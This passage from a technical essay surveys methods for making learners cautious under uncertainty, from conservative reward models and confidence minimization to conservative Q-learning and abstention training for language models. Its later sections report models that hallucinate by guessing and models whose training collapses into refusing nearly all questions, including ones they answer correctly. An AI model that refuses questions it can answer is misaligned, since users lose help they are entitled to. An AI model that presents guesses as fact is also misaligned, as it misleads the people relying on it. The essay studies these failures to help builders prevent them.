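0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

on average. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so guessing was better, and the model increasingly guessed as questions became less familiar. In the other version, abstaining earned 0, and the model increasingly abstained. The penalty for a wrong answer was 3 points in both.

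If abstaining earns A points, answering is better when the probability of being right is above (A + 3)/5. This threshold is 0.6 when A is 0 and 0 when A is −3. When A is −1.75, it is 0.25, the chance that a blind guess is right. For the model to abstain on unfamiliar questions, the reward for abstaining must be higher than the expected score of a blind guess, which depends on the number of options. Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with trivia questions, where a blind guess is almost never right and so earns close to −3 on average.

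### Conservative reward models

Longer answers contain many facts, and checking each one during reinforcement learning is slow and expensive, so developers often train a separate reward model to predict how good an answer is. The reward model also has to extrapolate when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. If all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the predictions for unfamiliar answers approached 1, whether or not the answers were true. If all of them were incorrect, the predictions approached 0.

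If the reward model scores an invented fact too highly, reinforcement learning trains the language model to invent more. If it scores a true but obscure fact too low, the language model may leave the fact out. Making the reward model more conservative reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second.

To train their reward model, Kang and colleagues generated answers with a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and counted the true and false facts using FActScore, an automated fact-checking tool. Each true fact added 2 points to an answer's score, and each false fact subtracted 3. The reward model learned to predict these scores. Because it started from the same pretrained Llama as the answer-writing model, subjects unfamiliar to one are usually unfamiliar to the other. The answer-writing model also tends to make more mistakes on those subjects, so the reward model is trained on low scores for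 unfamiliar material. The standard reward model in their comparison was trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, which could include true facts unfamiliar to Llama.

The table shows the average share of facts that were true in biographies and in summaries of book and film plots.

| Training method | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
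| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The conservative method gave about as many true facts as the standard reward model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from producing less information. When asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, for example, the model with only supervised fine-tuning invented a yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy, while the conservatively trained model gave a short, vague description that correctly mentioned puppets.

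It is not entirely clear why the conservative model worked better in this experiment. It learned from answers similar to those it later scored, while the standard model learned from another system's answers. That similarity could explain part of the improvement even without a cautious fallback. FActScore also supplied the training scores and measured the final results, so some of the gain may come from learning FActScore's errors. Testing with a different fact-checker and two reward models trained on equally similar answers would settle both questions.

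The study also leaves open how models behave when they know only part of an answer, which is common in practice. The clearest lesson for builders is to find the fine-tuning examples that the model can't answer from its own knowledge and decide what it should say in those cases.

### Training for low confidence

A more direct method is to show a classifier unfamiliar inputs during training and penalize it for being confident about them. The total loss is

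average of −ln p(correct class) on training data + λ × average of −ln p(class) on auxiliary data,

where the second average gives every class equal weight. For an input that appears only in the auxiliary data, this loss is smallest when all the classes have the same probability.

Hein and colleagues used noise images as auxiliary data, with a slightly different penalty that lowers the highest class probability. They also tried a stronger version, which searches near each noise image for the image that makes the network most confident, then lowers the network's confidence on it. The table shows the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks on different kinds of image.

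| Images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on altered noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs of other classes | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

All three networks made errors on 8.4% to 8.9% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so an ordinary test would hardly distinguish them. Training on noise reduced confidence on noise and house numbers but had no effect on photographs of unfamiliar objects, which look much more like the training data. The theorem still applied to even the strongest version, which reached 99.9% confidence when Hein and colleagues scaled noise up enough, although the median factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

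In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) concluded that auxiliary data work best when they include unfamiliar inputs like those the learner will meet in use. If the builder only wants to detect new classes, the auxiliary data can also contain familiar inputs, because the ordinary training loss counteracts the penalty on them.

The combined loss shows why. Suppose there are ten classes, λ is 0.5 and an input counts equally in both averages. If its correct class is certain, the best probability for that class is

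(1 + 0.5/10)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.70.

An unfamiliar input gets 0.10 for every class, so a threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The output can be used to decide when to abstain, but it is not a calibrated probability, because 0.70 is too low for an answer that is certain to be right.

Choi and colleagues compared their method with the earlier Outlier Exposure, which uses a fixed collection of unrelated images as auxiliary data. They measured the false alarm rate, the share of familiar images that a network flags as unfamiliar when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the rate was 72.1% with ordinary confidence scores, 59.4% with Outlier Exposure and 2.6% with the new method. The new method's accuracy on familiar images was 71.2%, compared with 73.9% for the ordinary network.

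Much of this advantage comes from training on data similar to the test data. Choi and colleagues' auxiliary data contained different images from the same sources as the test, while Outlier Exposure's did not come from those sources. Even training on data from the same sources didn't always help when the unfamiliar classes closely resembled the familiar ones. With half of the CIFAR-100 classes treated as familiar and the other half as new, the method reduced false alarms only from 68.8% to 67.3%, while accuracy on familiar images fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. The results were better on a similar split of CIFAR-10, where false alarms fell from 78.6% to 66.0% and accuracy fell by less than a point.

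Choi and colleagues train a classifier to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, using its mistakes on held-back data as the auxiliary set, so they need no examples from the new conditions. They trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three hospitals and tested it on images from two others. On the 90% of images where it was most confident, it was 82.5% accurate, compared with 70.4% for ordinary training and 74.0% for an ensemble of five networks. Under shifted conditions, the method beat the ensemble on three of four datasets with a fifth of the computation, but did worse on satellite images.

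Builders should use unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will work if they can collect them, and otherwise start with the learner's own mistakes. Adding noise also helps with strange inputs, but it doesn't replace realistic examples. Choi and colleagues' guarantee covers only inputs similar to those in the auxiliary data, and the method for detecting new classes needs further fine-tuning for each new setting.

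### Whether a capable learner would correct itself

All these methods rely on the builder to prevent overconfidence. People who discuss the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether builders will still need to do this. Some argue that a highly capable system would notice its own overconfidence after a few mistakes and correct it. The correction would be easy because, like temperature scaling, it only has to lower the stated confidence. An overconfident system would also waste effort on plans that fail, which would give it evidence of the problem and a reason to fix it.

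The reply is that this correction needs feedback. Measuring how often a system is right requires finding out what happened, which is slow or expensive for some questions. Its errors must also be tracked by kind of question, because a system with a good overall record can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, as in the earlier example of 1,000 forecasts. Its accuracy on some subjects may also never be checked because they seemed unimportant until circumstances changed.

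The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the optimistic argument concerns overconfidence across all subjects, and its defenders accept that poor predictions are more likely where data are scarce. They are probably right that a system with regular feedback could correct a general tendency toward overconfidence. But feedback is scarcest when a system extrapolates, and some decisions don't allow a second attempt. If an AI system wrongly concludes that a more powerful successor would be safe to build, it may discover the mistake only after building the successor.

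## Penalising over-optimistic value estimates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn rewards. Many agents estimate each action's value, the total reward they can expect after taking it, and pick the action with the highest estimate. Overestimates then do more harm than underestimates, because the agent picks the actions it overvalues and passes over the ones it undervalues.

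### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. This average would be 0.85 with three actions and 2.51 with a hundred.

This effect is called the "optimizer's curse". Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. The expected shortfall depends on how far apart the options' true values are. The table gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values, in units of the standard deviation of the estimation errors.

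| Gap between neighbouring true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

These figures come from a correction Smith and Winkler (2007) made to their paper. A simulation error had made the original figures too low, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and for normally distributed errors it uses the same formula as the Kalman gain. Suppose the actions' true values vary around 0 with a variance of 4. Action A has an estimate of 5 with an error variance of 1, and action B has an estimate of 6 with an error variance of 12. The gains are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for A and 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25 for B. Multiplying each estimate by its gain gives corrected estimates of 4 for A and 1.5 for B, so the agent should choose A, although B had the higher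 raw estimate.

The variance of the true values is usually unknown, but hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate it from the spread of the estimates. If ten estimates have a variance of about 1 and their errors also have a variance of 1, the true values probably differ very little, so the correction should pull all ten estimates close to their average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, reports that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one on decision trees a year later both used this kind of analysis.

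The correction works only if the error variances are accurate. A neural network may output a small error variance for an action absent from its training data, and the formula then barely reduces the overestimate.

### How overestimates spread

An agent often has to learn the value of an action before it has seen all the rewards that follow. It therefore builds a target from the next reward and its own estimates:

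target = reward + γ × highest estimated value in the next situation

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns from a prediction error called the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between the target and the current estimate.

Because the target contains a maximum, it is subject to the optimizer's curse. If the next situation offers the ten worthless actions described above, the target is too high by 1.54γ on average. The agent then uses the inflated estimate in the target for the preceding situation. If new errors of the same size arose independently at every step, the total bias b would satisfy b = γ(b + 1.54). It would reach 14 with γ = 0.9 and 152 with γ = 0.99. Real errors aren't this independent, but the calculation shows how small errors can produce very large overestimates.

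The bias grows fastest when the options are close. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyses options whose scores accumulate noise and splits the expected highest score into the premiums each round adds. With two options and independent noise of standard deviation 1, one round adds 0.56 if the options are tied but only 0.05 if one is ahead by 2.

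An agent that can try its actions corrects many of these errors, because it takes the overvalued action, receives a poor reward and lowers its estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs from a robot, and can't try actions to correct its estimates. As Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) explain in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the records show the outcomes of actions an earlier system or person chose, but the targets use the values of actions the new agent would choose.

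Suppose the driving records for a car contain only gentle turns, and the network extrapolates a value of 50 for a sharp turn whose true value is −20. The agent plans to turn sharply and also uses the 50 in the targets for earlier moments of the drive. Because the records include no sharp turns, they provide no data to correct the error. Kumar and colleagues report that overestimated values for unseen actions can persist even with a million training samples.

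### Weighting good and bad surprises unequally

Giving negative errors more weight than positive ones makes an agent more pessimistic. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, transform the temporal-difference errors during learning rather than the total reward. They prove that the resulting versions of several standard algorithms still converge under the usual conditions.

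Suppose an action pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. If positive errors have a weight of 0.2 and negative errors a weight of 0.8, the estimate v settles where the two pulls balance:

0.2 × (10 − v) = 0.8 × v, so v = 2.

Equal weights would give the average of 5. Statisticians call 2 the 0.2 expectile of the payoffs. It is also the average payoff for someone who believes the chance of winning is 0.2 instead of 0.5, so the weights have the same effect as underestimating the chance of winning. A later paper, also called *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, applies a utility function to the errors. With suitable functions, the agents show features of human choice described by prospect theory, such as different attitudes to risk for gains and losses.

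This method penalises actions whose observed outcomes vary, not actions the agent has rarely tried. If the agent has tried an action once and received 10, repeated training on that record raises the estimate to 10 whatever the weights, because every error is positive until then. After a thousand observations split evenly between 0 and 10, the estimate falls to 2. The agent is therefore least cautious when it has the least evidence. An action with no observations has no errors to weight, so its estimate comes entirely from extrapolation.

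Weighting prediction errors unequally is appropriate when the user dislikes variable outcomes, for example because a run of bad payoffs would bankrupt a firm. The result is a risk-adjusted value, so anyone who needs the expected reward must estimate it separately.

### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), Kumar and colleagues' method, lowers estimates directly where the records are missing. Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s. The main version minimizes

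α × average of [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) for recorded actions] + ½ × average of (Q(s, a) − target)².

The first part contains a sum over all possible actions, and the logarithm of that sum is a smooth approximation to the highest estimated value. Minimizing this logarithm lowers the highest estimates, while the subtracted term raises the estimates for actions in the recorded data. The number α sets the strength of both effects. The second part is the ordinary squared error on the recorded data.

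Suppose the estimates for three actions are 5, 4 and 10. The first action makes up 70% of the records for this situation, the second makes up 30%, and the third never appears. The slopes of the bracketed term are −0.69, −0.30 and +0.99, so training raises the first two estimates and lowers the third. The squared error keeps the first two close to their targets but doesn't constrain the third, which keeps falling until it is no longer among the highest.

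A variant replaces the logarithm with the average value under the agent's own policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each action. If π is the probability that the agent chooses an action and β is that action's share of the records, a table of separate estimates has the lowest loss at

Q = target − α(π/β − 1).

Let α be 1, and suppose the agent chooses each of two actions half the time. If one action makes up 10% of the records and the other makes up 90%, the penalty lowers the first action's estimate by 4 and raises the second's by 0.44. The agent's average estimate falls by 1.78. It wouldn't change if the agent chose actions in the same proportions as the records.

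The penalty also accumulates through the targets. If every later situation had the same penalty of 1.78 and γ were 0.99, the total reduction would be 178.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α makes the estimated value of the agent's policy a lower bound on its true value. The bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the estimates for individual actions can still be too high. With more data, a smaller α is enough. The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some neural networks, but Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

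The CQL experiments used D4RL, a collection of offline tasks. The scores in the table are scaled so that 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. Imitation means copying the recorded actions, and the constrained methods keep the agent's choices close to them.

| Task and source of the records | Ordinary method | Imitation | Best constrained method | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, medium skill | 0.9 | 6.6 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
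| One-legged hopper, medium and expert | 1.6 | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
| Two-legged walker, random and expert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Running robot, random and expert | 53.0 | 1.3 | 30.2 | 92.5 |
| Robot ant in a large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Robot hand turning a pen, cloned behaviour | 23.5 | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL had little advantage when a single policy had produced the records, but a large advantage when the records mixed good and bad behaviour. Simple imitation still did better on some tasks, including the pen task in the last row. The CQL scores are averages of only four training runs, and the rival methods' D4RL scores for the walking, hopping and running tasks come from an earlier paper. The results are from 2020, so they show that the penalty could work but not how it compares with current methods.

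CQL also learned to play Atari games from a small sample of another agent's recorded play. With 1% of the data, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of two other methods. With 10% of the data, its advantage was smaller, and one of the other methods scored higher than CQL on Asterix.

The penalty depends on how often an action appears in the records relative to how often the agent would choose it, not on how uncertain the model is. With a fixed α, an action that makes up 1% of ten million records gets the same penalty as one that makes up 1% of a thousand, even though the first has 100,000 examples, which may be enough to estimate its value precisely.

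*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports that CQL's performance fell as the share of random records rose in mixtures of random and expert behaviour for the walker and the running robot. A good policy differs more from such data, so it is penalised more. Having fewer expert examples may also explain part of the fall. The paper uses the size of the mismatch between policy and data, up to a set limit, to make the estimates less conservative, and proves that they remain lower bounds.

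### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Another common remedy is to train several networks and use the lowest of their estimates for each action. If ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the errors are independent with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.54 with one network. Taking the lower of two estimates for each action reduces this average to 0.67, and taking the lowest of five reduces it to −0.19, a slight underestimate.

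The calculation assumes independent errors, but the members of an ensemble can share mistakes, as described earlier. In offline training, an inflated value can also enter the targets and raise every network's estimates together. Kumar and colleagues measured how far the estimated values exceeded the rewards that the policies actually earned on three hopper datasets:

| Records | Lowest of 2 networks | Lowest of 20 networks | Constrained method (BEAR) | CQL |
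|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | 3.7 million | 24,050 | 66 | −43 |
| Mixed | 15 million | 2,470 | 1,399 | −11 |
| Medium | 26 trillion | 885,000 | 4 | −7 |

Twenty networks overestimated much less than two, but still enormously. Adding networks didn't consistently help. On the medium dataset, ten networks overestimated by about a trillion, while four overestimated by 438 million. CQL was the only method with negative numbers throughout, meaning it underestimated the rewards. A version that pushed all values down without raising those of the recorded actions underestimated them by much more, at −151, −23 and −157.

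Ensembles may still be useful, but these results show that a builder has to check the size of the value estimates. For a simulated robot, this means running the policy and comparing the reward it earns with the estimate. If a trial would be dangerous, an estimate far above any total reward in the recorded data is a warning sign.

The optimizer's curse also affects language models that learn from a reward model. If a developer generates 100 equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, independent errors of standard deviation 1 inflate its score by 2.51 on average. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes answers with inflated scores more likely.

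Taking the lowest score from several reward models can help here too. Suppose three models score one answer 6, 6 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 2. The second answer has the higher average, but taking the minimum favours the first. If all three models started from the same pretrained model, they may share its errors, which taking the minimum won't correct. The conservative reward models described earlier address such errors through their training data instead.

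### Noisy and extreme value errors

Inverse-variance weighting can also reduce the influence of unreliable targets. Suppose an agent has two targets for the same action. One is 10, with a variance of 1. The other is 40, with a variance of 9, because it relies on a poorly known next situation. The ordinary average is 25, while inverse-variance weights give

(10/1 + 40/9)/(1/1 + 1/9) = 13.

The lower weight helps only because there is a better target than 40. If 40 were the only target, the estimate would still reach it, but more slowly. Weighting by variance therefore helps when targets differ in quality, but an agent that learns from fixed records still needs some other protection against overestimating unseen actions. The variance must also include the model uncertainty in the next situation's value, or the least reliable targets may get the most weight.

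Robust losses limit the influence of large value errors. *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (Patterson, Liao and White, 2022) illustrates why they are needed with an agent that must walk along the edge of a cliff. The agent receives a large penalty for falling off and loses 1 point for every other step. To act well, it only needs to know that stepping off is worse than walking on. Under the squared error, a network with limited capacity is trained mainly to predict the exact size of the penalty and may rank the other actions wrongly.

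Many programs clip each temporal-difference error, which can cause overestimates. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 in 99% of cases and −100 in 1%, so its true value is −1. If the program clips errors at 1 in either direction, the −100 outcome lowers the estimate only as much as an error of −1 would. The estimate v settles where 0.99 × (−v) = 0.01 × 1, which gives v of about −0.01, so the agent underestimates the expected loss by a factor of about 100.

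Patterson and colleagues instead apply Huber's function to the average temporal-difference error in each situation, which they call the Bellman error. In the example, the average error is 0 when the estimate is the true value, −1, so the true value is still the best answer. If the agent can store a separate value for every situation, the true values solve the squared, absolute and Huber versions. The versions differ when situations have to share parameters, because the loss then determines which situations get the larger errors.

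In one test problem, two situations looked the same to the agent, so it had to give them the same value. The squared loss led to a solution about twenty times worse than the Huber loss did. On simple chains of situations with few such conflicts, the squared loss did slightly better. Patterson and colleagues suggest that a builder who knows nothing about the problem might prefer a robust loss.

Patterson and colleagues then compared their control algorithm, QRC-Huber, with three others on five standard tasks, running each algorithm 100 times per task. Only QRC-Huber was consistently among the best. DQN, a widely used algorithm that clips errors, did far worse on average on four of the five tasks, even though they had tried 120 settings for it and only 6 for QRC-Huber. However, the experiments were short, which favoured fast learners, and one task was the cliff, which they had designed to be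 hard for squared errors. They note that DQN can do well on two of the other tasks given more training.

A Huber loss can make training more stable, but it treats positive and negative errors alike, so it doesn't lower the estimated value of an action just because the records lack it.

### When pessimism slows later learning

Many developers first train an agent on recorded data and then let it improve by acting. Low value estimates that help in the first stage can cause problems in the second.

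Suppose the best action has a true value of 100 but a conservative estimate of 20. Once the agent can act, it happens to try another action first and learns that its value is 30. Since 30 is more than 20, the agent switches to the worse action. Its performance drops, and it returns to the better action only if it explores enough to discover the underestimate. An overestimate would have led the agent to try the better action and correct the error, which is why exploration methods often favour optimistic estimates.

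*Cal-QL* (2023) addresses this transition by calibrating value estimates during offline training so that later learning is more efficient. One way to do this is to use the recorded policy's average reward as a floor. If that policy earned 60 on average, training stops pushing estimates down once they reach 60. The best action then keeps an estimate of at least 60, so the agent no longer abandons it after finding an alternative worth 30. If the floor also leaves the alternative's estimate at 60, trying it lowers that estimate to 30 and the agent returns to the best action.

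The floor comes from observed rewards, so it doesn't depend on extrapolation. But it allows an unseen action worth −20 to keep an estimate of 60, which is acceptable if the agent can safely try the action and learn from it. If one trial could cause serious harm, the builder should keep the stronger penalty and test the action in a simulation or on a small scale first.

### Learning when to be cautious

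All these methods need someone to decide what to penalize and how much. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) asked whether an agent could find the cautious action for itself. Their agent saw handwritten digits and had eleven possible actions. Ten named a digit, earning 1 point if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, asking for help, always earned 0.25.

They then showed the agent pictures of clothing. A blind guess among ten digits earns 0.1 on average, so asking for help looks better. But an agent that used a single network to predict rewards and chose the highest prediction asked for help on fewer than 2% of these pictures. Such an agent guesses if even one of its ten unreliable predictions exceeds 0.25. If the predictions average 0.1 with independent errors of standard deviation 0.3, the highest averages 0.56. The optimizer's curse can therefore make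 the cautious fallback described in the previous section fail, even when the network's predictions are right on average.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 networks, each from a different random start, to predict the rewards. They repeatedly drew N of these networks, found the k that predicted the lowest reward for the agent's current policy, and improved the policy according to those k. With N = 20 and k = 1, each improvement is based on the lowest of 20 predictions. The networks all predict that asking for help earns 0.25, but their predictions of what each digit would earn for a picture of a boot vary, so this procedure favours asking for help.

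When the agent prepared for one picture at a time, it asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures and 68% of the letter pictures. It usually guessed a digit only for letters that look like one, such as "o" and "s". It asked for help on 2% of ordinary digits, and its accuracy on them stayed between 96% and 99%. When it prepared for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on only 29% of them. In that case, the algorithm looked for networks that were pessimistic on average across 10,000 pictures, and such a network can still be optimistic about many of them.

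Agents can also be cautious without asking for help. In another task, the agent learned to ask for help when a signal showed that it was available and to make low-stakes guesses when it wasn't. In a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training and then on the road during testing. Agents that planned for the average prediction almost always drove at full speed. The more robust agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks had generalised the collision penalty from the ditches to the road.

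Every digit picture has one fixed reward for each action, so the original task has no noise. With methods that protect only against noise, including the unequal error weights described above, an agent would behave like an ordinary one on this task, so any caution has to come from model uncertainty.

The agent's caution also depends on having enough experience. Mohammedalamen and colleagues repeated the digit task with a little noise in the rewards and only 1% of the training pictures, and preparing for the worst no longer made the agent more cautious. The networks had too few training examples to consistently predict the small, reliable reward for asking for help. With 10% of the pictures, the effect returned and was stronger than with the full set. A builder who expects the agent to be in danger from the start can't rely on this method and should specify a safe action in advance.

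The method removes the hand-set penalty for each task, but the builder still chooses k and N, which determine how pessimistic the agent is. It also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about the rewards. The driving agent, for example, knew exactly how far its car would move and was uncertain only about the reward for hitting an obstacle on the road.

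## Training language models to admit uncertainty without falling silent

A language model can say "I don't know", but most tests give that reply the same score as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact. For example, when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

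### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first abstains on those 40 questions, and the second guesses. If only right answers count, the first scores 60 and the second averages 64. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the first still scores 60, but the second averages 28 because it gets an average of 36 guesses wrong.

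Kalai and colleagues trace language models' errors to pretraining. A developer can use a pretrained model to sort valid statements from false ones by checking whether the model gives each statement a probability above some cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also produce errors, at a rate at least roughly twice its sorting error rate. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

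Later training could teach the model to admit what it doesn't know, but developers compare models on tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore think that adding more hallucination tests won't help much unless the scoring of the main tests changes. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question of the main tests and scoring answers as in the threshold bets described earlier, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, where t is the answer threshold. *Nature* published a version of the argument in 2026.

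AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, already subtracts a point for each wrong answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 33 of the more than 36 public frontier models in the test's results had negative scores, which means they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

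Newer figures are available only second-hand, so they are worth checking against the test's own results before any decision relies on them. The blog Live in the Future gives GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%. With a penalty of 1 it would score 20 points per 100 questions, but with a penalty of 4 it would score −91, far below the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. The blog gives lower hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 (36%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (50%), so models differ widely in how often they abstain when they don't know the answer.

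### How training can silence a model

The obvious way to apply the remedy is to use the same points as rewards in reinforcement learning and allow "I don't know" as a response. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour.

Che and colleagues show that this method can teach a model to refuse everything, including questions it answers well. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers, and let v be the raw score that determines *a* through the logistic formula. An answer that is right with probability p has an expected score of m = p − λ(1 − p), so the expected reward is *a* × m. Its slope with respect to v is

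a(1 − a) × m.

The anchor pulls v back towards its starting value v₀ with a slope of

−a(1 − a) × β(v − v₀),

where β is the anchor's strength. Both slopes contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the rewards nor the anchor gives it much of a push to start again.

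This wouldn't matter if the model had a separate v for each question, because m is positive for questions it answers well and v would rise there. But a model uses shared parameters for all questions. Suppose the penalty is 4.5, which gives a threshold of 0.82, and the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.2 chance on the rest. The average reward for answering is 0.45 on the first half, −3.4 on the second, and −1.475 overall. Training therefore lowers the shared part of v, and the probability of answering falls for both halves. By the time the model could learn to tell the two halves apart, it hardly answers anything, so it gets almost no rewards to learn from.

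The collapse happens only if answering every question loses points on average. With a penalty of 1, answering the same questions would earn 0.8 and −0.6, an average of 0.1, so the model wouldn't collapse. Che and colleagues prove that the other two requirements are shared parameters of a certain kind and abstention as a separate action.

The anchor only weakly discourages total silence because its penalty for never answering has a limit. If the model starts by answering 88% of questions, that penalty is β × ln(1/0.12), or 2.12β. Common values of β run from 0.001 to 0.05, so the penalty is at most 0.11 points per question. In the example above, silence improves the score by 0.88 × 1.475 = 1.30 points. An anchor that measured the difference between old and new behaviour in the opposite direction would have no such limit, but standard training doesn't use it.

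The reward curve can look like steady improvement even as the model falls silent. In the example, the average reward climbs from −1.30 towards 0 as the model stops answering. A builder should therefore track coverage during training, especially on questions the model can answer.

### The collapse in practice

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using short trivia questions. The training set mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering every question lost points. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, signalling either an answer or a refusal, which let the researchers read the exact probability that it would answer.

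They then measured this probability on 500 separate questions that the model could answer well. In all three training runs, the median fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. But when they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

A control experiment identified the reward signal on the hard questions as the cause of the collapse. Removing that signal and changing nothing else kept the median at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's slope was 0 and the anchor's was below 0.0000000002, while the reward's slope in the control run was 108.

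In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering almost entirely but later recovered. Given the option to abstain, it started by answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. By the end of the run, the median probability was 1.0 and the mean was 0.65. However, few developers would continue a run that had produced almost only refusals for thousands of steps.

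These experiments used one family of models and training sets built to meet the conditions for collapse. The forced choice at the first token is also simpler than ordinary conversation, where a model can refuse in many ways or give half an answer. The experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real model, but not how often it would happen in ordinary training.

### When normalization erases the penalty

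GRPO, a common training method, introduces another problem. For each question, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The table shows the training signal for a wrong answer in a group of eight where the other seven responses are abstentions.

| Penalty λ | Reward | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
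|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.88 | −2.65 |
| 4 | −4 | −3.50 | −2.65 |
| 9 | −9 | −7.88 | −2.65 |

A right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. Right and wrong answers now count equally, so training favours answering whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. Whatever penalty the builder chose, the effective penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. With a nominal penalty of 4.5, for example, the model learns to answer questions it has a 0.6 chance of getting right, although the threshold should be 0.82.

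Che and colleagues derived this result for models that answer so rarely that a group contains at most one answer. When answers are more common, the penalty still pushes the model back towards silence on the same questions. The two pressures balance when the model answers about once per group, so the abstention rate depends on the group size, not the penalty. The collapse described above had a different cause, because that experiment's method subtracts an average but doesn't divide.

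The size of the penalty also has no effect on the training signals when a group contains only two different rewards. If four of eight responses are right and four are wrong, the signals are +1 and −1 whatever the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most groups in its training runs contained only one or two different rewards. The paper uses this to explain an earlier failure by Jiayun Wu and colleagues, who had tried to train a model to follow a confidence target given in the prompt, such as "be right at least 80% of the time when you answer". The model's rate of wrong answers barely changed with the target. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise from training on many targets at once, and Mohamadi and colleagues argued that a single model lacks the capacity to follow them all.

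He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, which brought back a problem that the division had hidden. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, but a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, so questions with high targets dominate training and make it unstable. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a target t by

(1 − t)^b,

and raise b from 0 to 1 over the course of training. For a target of 0.9, the rewards for right and wrong answers shrink from 1 and −9 at the start to 0.1 and −0.9 at the end. The threshold stays at 0.9 throughout because multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't change when answering beats abstaining.

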